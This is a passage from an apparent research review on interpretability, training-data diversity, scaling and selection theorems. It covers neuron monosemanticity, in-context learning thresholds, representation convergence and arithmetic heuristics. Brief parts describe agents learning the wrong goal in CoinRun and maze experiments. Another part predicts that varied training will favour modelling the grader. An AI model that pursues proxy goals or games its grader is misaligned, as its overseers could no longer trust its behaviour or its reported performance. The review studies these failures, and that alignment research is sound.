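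Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features. They explain that storing features in superposition complicates computation even if we can identify every feature perfectly. Features in one layer affect features in the next through the narrow residual stream, so two unrelated features whose directions overlap will appear to be connected, an accidental connection called an interference weight. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they link were never active together. A strong connection in the weights therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference weights a central obstacle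 to explaining a whole model rather than its response to one example.

All this work assumes that features correspond to directions, with the distance along a direction giving the feature's strength. If so, adding more of a vector should only intensify one feature. Hewitt (2026) challenges this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by training a single vector that makes a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly the vector is added to the activations. This shows that a model can respond to a direction in a highly non-linear way, but not that it represents its own features like this.

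### What single neurons do

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons in large language models rarely corresponded to clean features. In a 2023 test on a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a much longer list.

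In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, reports both of those results but now disputes the view they supported. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

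These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against treating the 90 per cent as precise. The figures also depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata treats as offshoots of the main job. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final state might think its inputs were unrelated.

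Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined what neurons do to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The prompts look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

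The new results therefore don't simply reverse those of the 2023 studies, which judged neurons by the inputs that made them fire and used weaker tools and, in one case, a tiny model. A neuron like the one for "John" could fail that test and still have a single effect. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron with one clear effect may be only a small part of a mechanism.

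Other studies measured how many neurons matter at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some mixed unrelated roles.

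*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These figures do not test the claim that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, since a model could use many neurons that each have a single job.

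Cammarata also offers a different account, in which a network short of capacity merges similar concepts. In versions of an image classifier that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. This resembles the one-bit vacuum cleaner more than the pentagon, where neighbouring features need have nothing in common. The two kinds of compression should lead to different mistakes. A network that merges similar cases will confuse two models of car even when each appears alone, while one that overlaps unrelated features will handle each well alone but make mistakes when several occur together.

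A large model may do both. A layer typically has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so even if each neuron served only one function, their output directions could not all be orthogonal.

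## Whether training data supply the variety the theorems assume

A network's training data limit what it can learn, as its size does. The selection theorems assume an agent that does well at every task in a large family. Whether a real network does well at all those tasks depends largely on what varied during its training.

### What training offers in place of the theorems' tasks

Richens and Everitt assume low regret under every mixture of local interventions. A true-or-false variable allows four local interventions (leave it alone, make it true, make it false, or flip its value), so 20 such variables allow 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, before any mixing. Richens and colleagues assume success at long either-or bets on every transition, which means about a million bets in the earlier example with 20 states. Training couldn't go through a trillion combinations one by one. It could cover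 a million bets, but engineers don't normally train agents on them.

| What the theorems assume | Pretraining on text | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low regret under every mixture of local interventions | Circumstances vary widely, but nobody controls which ones vary together | Designers vary some features and leave others fixed |
| Low regret on long either-or bets about every transition | No actions, so no such bets | Mostly single goals, with few repeated attempts |
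| A way back from every state to every other | No counterpart | Resets between attempts, rarely within them |
| A full view of the state | Only what the text mentions | Complete in some games, partial in most software |
| A limit on the worst-case regret | Low average loss | High average reward |

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that don't change the outcome they are about, and pretraining meets this condition because predicting a text doesn't change the text. Agents trained by reinforcement learning change their surroundings, so the 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues suits them better.

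The 2025 theorem assumes the agent can get back from every state, but many real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In training, the simulator usually restores the starting position after each episode, but the goals in the proof require many tries within one episode. If designers gave the agent a reset action, it could recover even from pushing a Sokoban box into a corner, and the assumption would hold for every state the agent can reach from the start.

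### How many tasks it takes

Training can only sample the variety that the theorems assume, so the network has to generalise from the sample. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how large the sample must be in a simple case of in-context learning. In this kind of learning, a network learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

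Each task was a list of eight hidden weights. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs and an output equal to the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. A transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks and trained the transformer only on those, with fresh examples every time.

They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first averages over the list of training tasks, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better, and no predictor can beat it on those tasks. The second, ridge regression, estimates the regression weights from the examples alone, with a slight pull towards zero. It is the best predictor when any weights could come up.

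Suppose there is only one weight, and it was always 2 or 5 in training. The prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 3 and an input of 2 gives 6. For an input of 10, the predictor with the list of training weights outputs 20, because a weight of 2 fits the examples better than 5. Ridge regression outputs about 29, close to the 30 given by a weight of 3, which fits the examples exactly.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor that had the list of training tasks, and it did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. More training on the same tasks moved it away from ridge regression below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer above it. At 32,768 tasks, the standard run contained about 3,900 prompts for each task, so the transformer had plenty of opportunity to specialise.

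Good performance in training can't explain this result, because above the threshold the predictor that has the list of training tasks would still have had a lower training loss. A theorem about the best performer on those tasks would therefore describe a solution that gradient descent did not reach. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation. A transformer of this size has about 1.6 million parameters, and at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, it could store each of the 262,144 weights in 32,768 tasks to about 20 bits. Raventós and colleagues also found that the transformer did better on new tasks than a predictor that remembers the list only approximately.

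The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Doubling the number of weights per task only about doubled the threshold, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. This is encouraging for larger problems if the pattern continues beyond the 32 weights the researchers tested.

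The new tasks in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. They treated each task as a direction in ten dimensions and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a central one. Once that angle reached about 120°, the transformers handled every direction equally well. With noisy examples, the angle had to reach about 135°.

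The generalisation is smaller than these angles make it look. In ten dimensions, about 94 per cent of all directions lie within 120° of the centre, and over 99 per cent lie within 135°. Transformers trained on the nearer half of all directions still did worse on the other half. But when training extended to 120°, the missing tasks were up to 60° from any training task, and a predictor that assumed every task came from the training region could not have solved them.

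*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in other settings, such as predicting draws from urns. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on varied tasks can generalise to tasks with zero probability in training, and reports similar results in GPT-2.

### Which things vary

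Training on many tasks does not provide enough variety if the same feature stays fixed in all of them. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced 16 video games with program-generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. When agents instead trained on levels in a fixed order, they mastered the first several but did very badly when the order changed.

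In one of these games, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin, which is normally at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on varied levels of this kind, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59 per cent of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small lead may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

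All those levels contained almost no information about whether the coin or the right-hand end mattered. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In a maze with cheese in one corner, however, agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until it could appear over quite a large region.

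Average reward allows such mistakes when the levels that reveal them are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the best possible score on a level is 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 2 per cent of levels, and training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.05 of the best possible average. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so it meets the stopping criterion. In two of the games they tested, ordinary training produced this failure until about 10 per cent of levels were revealing. In a third, the threshold was about 1 per cent.

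They also tested training in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and presents them more often. They prove that an agent with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret does nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels. Real adversaries are imperfect, but the best one worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. That adversary could calculate the best achievable score on each level, which designers can rarely do. Of the methods considered here, this comes closest to producing the worst-case bound the theorems assume, though only for the levels the adversary can find or generate.

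An agent that ignores the coin may still have a good model of the level. It can run, jump and avoid enemies in places it has never seen, but it has learned the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an environment ambiguous when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but could lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The selection theorems take the goal as given, so they can't show which of the two an agent has learned.

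When training data do not distinguish between possible goals, inductive bias determines which one an agent pursues, and the result varies between experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach one object or two in succession, then tested each on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. In about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, although training had never required such a choice. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so the order of training matters as well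 as its variety.

### More environments for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models now uses many environments at once. *RLVE* (2025) compared training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments that set problems and check the answers automatically. For all four language models it tested, training on more environments led to better results on 50 held-out environments. This is good evidence that variety improves competence on new tasks, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from an internal model of anything.

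*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments, and compared it with one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The model trained on artificial problems did better in mathematics, which neither set covered. The two sets differed in the kinds of problem as well as the number of environments, so variety may not be the only cause.

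*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks under fixed rules can't substitute for changing the rules. The selection theorems support this distinction, since an agent can handle every goal in a fixed environment without the causal knowledge it would need if the environment changed. Some things usually stay fixed even when environments vary. According to *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training often keeps a single harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The grader may also stay fixed, and van der Weij and colleagues predict that varied training will favour modelling the grader.

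### What a network can learn from records

A language model in pretraining only reads text. If that text shows only that infections and fevers occur together, the model cannot learn from any amount of it which causes the other.

The identifiability objection is that the training data may not determine which of two variables causes the other. An agent with low regret under every intervention would have to know this, so Richens and Everitt conclude that training can't reliably produce one unless the data, or some further assumption, determine the causal direction. Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causation, has argued on similar grounds that systems learning only from observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments.

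In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply that passive data can include other people's interventions. A record that a drug lowered a patient's fever without affecting the infection is evidence about cause and effect, whether the network chose the drug or only read about it.

In one experiment, a network learned by imitating recorded actions. Each record involved five variables with a new set of causal links. An expert changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In the training records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the tests it did, and the network had to do its own experiments and then make E as large as possible. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more often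 than four simpler rules did, including two based on correlations.

The network had learned how to discover causal links, rather than the links themselves. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about a different ability, acting well as soon as one learns what has changed, without experimenting first. In a follow-up test, Lampinen and colleagues found that the network had to intervene on the variables and not just watch them. A language model that can run code may be able to do such experiments, but one that has to answer a single question cannot.

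Explanations also helped. In another experiment, the rewarded object in every training example stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone couldn't show which feature mattered. When networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, they later chose objects by shape, and the same was true for colour and texture. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could apply a method of experimenting to a new feature after four examples, but only if the prompt included explanations or written reasoning.

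Ordinary text contains many descriptions of interventions and their effects. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing often states directly what an intervention does. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models can also learn causal structure by comparing many contexts to find which words make a difference to what follows, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. The analogy is limited because an experimenter chooses what to vary, whereas in text two circumstances may always change together.

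*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model with the right causal assumptions but the wrong probabilities is not guaranteed to predict interventions correctly. For example, a language model might learn from text that damp rugs make wheels slip, but no text records how often a particular vacuum cleaner slips on a particular rug.

### Checking a training run

Training routinely achieves low average loss on the tasks it includes, which is the condition closest to what the theorems about average regret assume. It meets other conditions only in part. Some simulators show the whole state and let the agent return from any state, and some vary many features of the environment. Ordinary training does not ensure success under every intervention or limit worst-case regret.

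In reinforcement learning, designers can check much of this variety before training starts. They can list the features of the simulator and record how often each one changes independently of the others. In the original CoinRun training, the coin's position relative to the end of the level never changed. If a feature changes in 2 per cent of levels and the designers accept an average regret of 0.05, training may produce an agent that ignores that feature.

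After training, researchers can change one feature at a time and measure the regret, then use an adversary to search for cases where the regret is higher. The search gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret, but it cannot rule out a worse case.

Designers can test whether an agent has a model of the transitions by giving it either-or goals. Lu and colleagues recommend requiring a high success rate on short goals that depend on one transition, rather than accepting frequent failure on very long ones. Their method needs the true transition probabilities, which designers can often read from their simulator. The agent must also accept arbitrary goals, which one trained for a single reward may not do.

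The experiment by Raventós and colleagues suggests a further test, which is to keep training on the same tasks and measure performance on new ones. If that performance gets worse, the network is probably specialising and needs more varied tasks rather than more training on the same ones. This test is practical for a collection of 256 environments but much harder for pretraining, because there is no agreed way to divide text into tasks and count them.

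## What large models show, and whether scale brings them closer to the theorems

Ordinary training limits only the average loss, but that average keeps falling as models grow. Large models might therefore meet the theorems' assumptions even though nobody designs their training for that purpose. Researchers have measured how loss, consistency, internal representations and stated preferences change with scale, and have traced how some fairly large models do arithmetic.

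### How far the loss falls

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted their loss with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a text will continue. They estimated it at 1.69. The other two terms are the excess loss, which comes from having too few parameters and too little data. The excess is the closest thing in pretraining to regret.

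With their estimates of A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, the part of the excess that depends on model size is as follows.

| Parameters | Excess loss due to limited size |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 |
| 10 billion | 0.162 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 |

Each tenfold increase in size divides this excess by about 2.2. The excess never reaches zero, so a theorem about strictly optimal predictors never quite applies.

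A small average can also include very large errors. If a model gives the right token a thousandth of the probability that a perfect predictor would, its loss on that token is about 6.9 higher. An average excess of 0.074 allows one such error in every 93 tokens. If only one token in a million depends on what happens to robots near stairs, a model could be this wrong on all of those tokens and its average loss would rise by only 0.000007. By the formula, a model would need about 7 × 10²² parameters to make the excess due to size that small.

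Real models probably learn about stairs long before that, but the evidence has to come from questions about stairs. The average loss is compatible with either possibility, because it measures how well a model fits its training distribution, and the formula would be the same whether the model used rules or stored answers.

### Getting the same thing right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency more directly. They wrote 136 families of four questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family test the same skill with different details. The researchers gave each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated each model's chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in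 a row.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average chance of getting all 16 attempts right was 86 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of failure, that figure would be 61 per cent. If a model always failed the same 3 per cent of questions, spread randomly over the families, and never failed the others, it would be about 89 per cent. Most of the best models' mistakes are therefore on questions they consistently get wrong. The scores of the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, imply that it got about 2 per cent of the questions wrong in all six runs.

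Its average regret on this benchmark was therefore about 0.02, but its worst-case regret was close to 1. Even on these simple questions, a theorem that assumes low regret on every task would not apply to it, though one that assumes low average regret might apply if the tasks were suitable.

Scale does help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, answered 69 per cent of questions correctly on a single try but had only a 19 per cent chance of getting all 16 attempts right. Larger models from the same company were usually more consistent. One exception was the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 86 per cent, ahead of the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon at 81 per cent. Nearly every model could get at least one of the 16 attempts right, so the larger models were mainly better in reliability.

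A model's success on one question was weak evidence that it would succeed on the variants. When one of the top 12 models failed any of the four questions in a family, it usually failed only one. Different models tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models rarely failed the other three variants.

These failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. People have a model of mugs and still got only 91 per cent of the original questions right, so mistakes alone don't show that a system lacks one.

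### Whether models converge

If the theorems about competent agents applied to large models, we might expect those models to represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are already starting to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with images and text as the shadows.

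Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task leaves fewer representations that work for every task. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. A bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice among those that fit. The argument from many tasks is close to the selection theorems, and simplicity plays the same role as minimality in the convergence result of *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

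They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Some networks are trained to predict whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity of two observations in the best such network matches how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every image and every caption preserved all the information about the underlying event, such networks would end up with the same similarities whether they were trained on images or captions. Real captions leave out most of an image, and some things, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to show in a photograph.

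To measure convergence in real models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that image's caption. The score is the fraction of the ten that matched, which would average about 0.01 for unrelated models. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with vision models, but the highest was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

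Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the score is high only because the collection is small. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be just another car. With millions to choose from, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

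The score for images and text stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. This is good evidence that image and text models form similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions brought the models closer, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

Some similarity measures also rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Representations with many dimensions can look alike by chance, and a deeper model gives researchers more layers to pick the best match from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layers. They then counted only similarity above a level that shuffled data rarely reach.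 If that level is 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

After this correction, a common measure of overall similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. Its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that of the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question.

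Researchers also dispute whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones did not follow the earlier trend when ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the correlation between similarity to a vision model and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depends on the captions used. It was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Similarity to a vision model did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test.

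Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their result supports the trend only for the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues also accept. Another difficulty, pointed out in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), is that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with scale.

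All of this concerns a model's knowledge, in the sense of which things it treats as alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging to. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function.

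### Arithmetic by many rules

Researchers can study that function in language models by looking at arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the right answers, and they matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes all the numbers in that range more likely.

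Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule does. If a second neuron boosted numbers ending in 8, both neurons would boost only 158, 168 and 178. A third that boosted numbers from 140 to 160 would leave 158, the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither memorization of whole sums nor a proper algorithm.

Their experiments support the claim that the models use these rules. Disabling the neurons whose rules matched a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other neurons. Problems that one model got wrong had slightly more matching rules on average than problems it got right, but together those rules gave the right answer less support.

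Gradient descent also reached this solution differently than it did in the small networks that first memorized answers and later replaced them with a rule. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage where it did arithmetic well. Later training added more heuristics and dropped less important ones. The researchers found no sign that a different mechanism had come first.

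Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on the level of description. The overlapping ranges resemble the overlapping groups of numbers that McCracken and colleagues found in networks trained on modular addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is also part rule and part lookup table. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that receives one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

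In a more recent study, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to do addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and so might be expected to move six places round it, as in the Clock algorithm.

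To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, and activations from the question about August made it complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. The model therefore does not use the circle of months to do the addition, even though the circle is decodable.

The copying also showed that the model could compute the right sum and still answer wrongly. When it got a month question wrong, the copied activations still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. When asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, the model had calculated 30 but failed to convert it to June. A method that recovers a model only from answers would not detect these correct sums.

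All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. For newer ones, Kelly and colleagues report evidence about behaviour, but not about neurons. On families of questions about mathematics and following exact rules, Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of getting all 16 attempts right was 55 per cent with little reasoning and 97.5 per cent with a lot. On questions about images, extra reasoning raised it only from 67 to 70 per cent. Reasoning probably helped more with mathematics and exact rules because a model can carry out an exact procedure over many steps even if each step depends on heuristics. The smallest models still made most of the mistakes in simple text procedures. In about a third of all such mistakes, the model had derived the right result before giving a different answer.

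### Preferences and utility functions

Coherence theorems are selection theorems about choices. They imply that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can end up worse off and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one it prefers. After three swaps it has the drink it started with and is three pence poorer.

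In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices already fit a utility function. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, asked models to choose between pairs of them, and fitted a utility to each outcome. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so 500 utilities can predict the choices only if those choices largely follow a single ranking. The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a preference cycle like the drinks example. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results.

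This finding is about goals only as the models' answers express them, and it has possible explanations that don't involve a coherence theorem. A small model that misunderstands a question will answer partly at random, so understanding questions better would by itself make its choices more coherent. A model could also pick up a consistent ranking from the opinions in its training text. Neither explanation requires training to have penalised models for losing out through circular preferences.

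Critics doubt that the preferences are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences language models express can change a great deal with the format of the question. If so, a fitted utility function may describe only how a model answers one questionnaire, not preferences it expresses across formats.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent. They also varied the wording, labels and language of the questions, and found that the fitted utilities remained similar.

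Both findings can be right, because an average can be stable when individual answers are not. Suppose a model picks outcome A 90 per cent of the time when A comes first and 30 per cent of the time when it comes second. On average it picks A 60 per cent of the time, which looks like a mild preference for A. The utility function describes that average well, but it is wrong about the cases where A comes second, because the model then usually picks the other outcome.

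A goal should also guide choices outside the questionnaire. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance with several options, but it leaves many choices unexplained. The researchers could also use probes to decode the utilities from the activations, more accurately in larger models. This doesn't show that a model uses the utilities, which researchers could test by editing the stored values.
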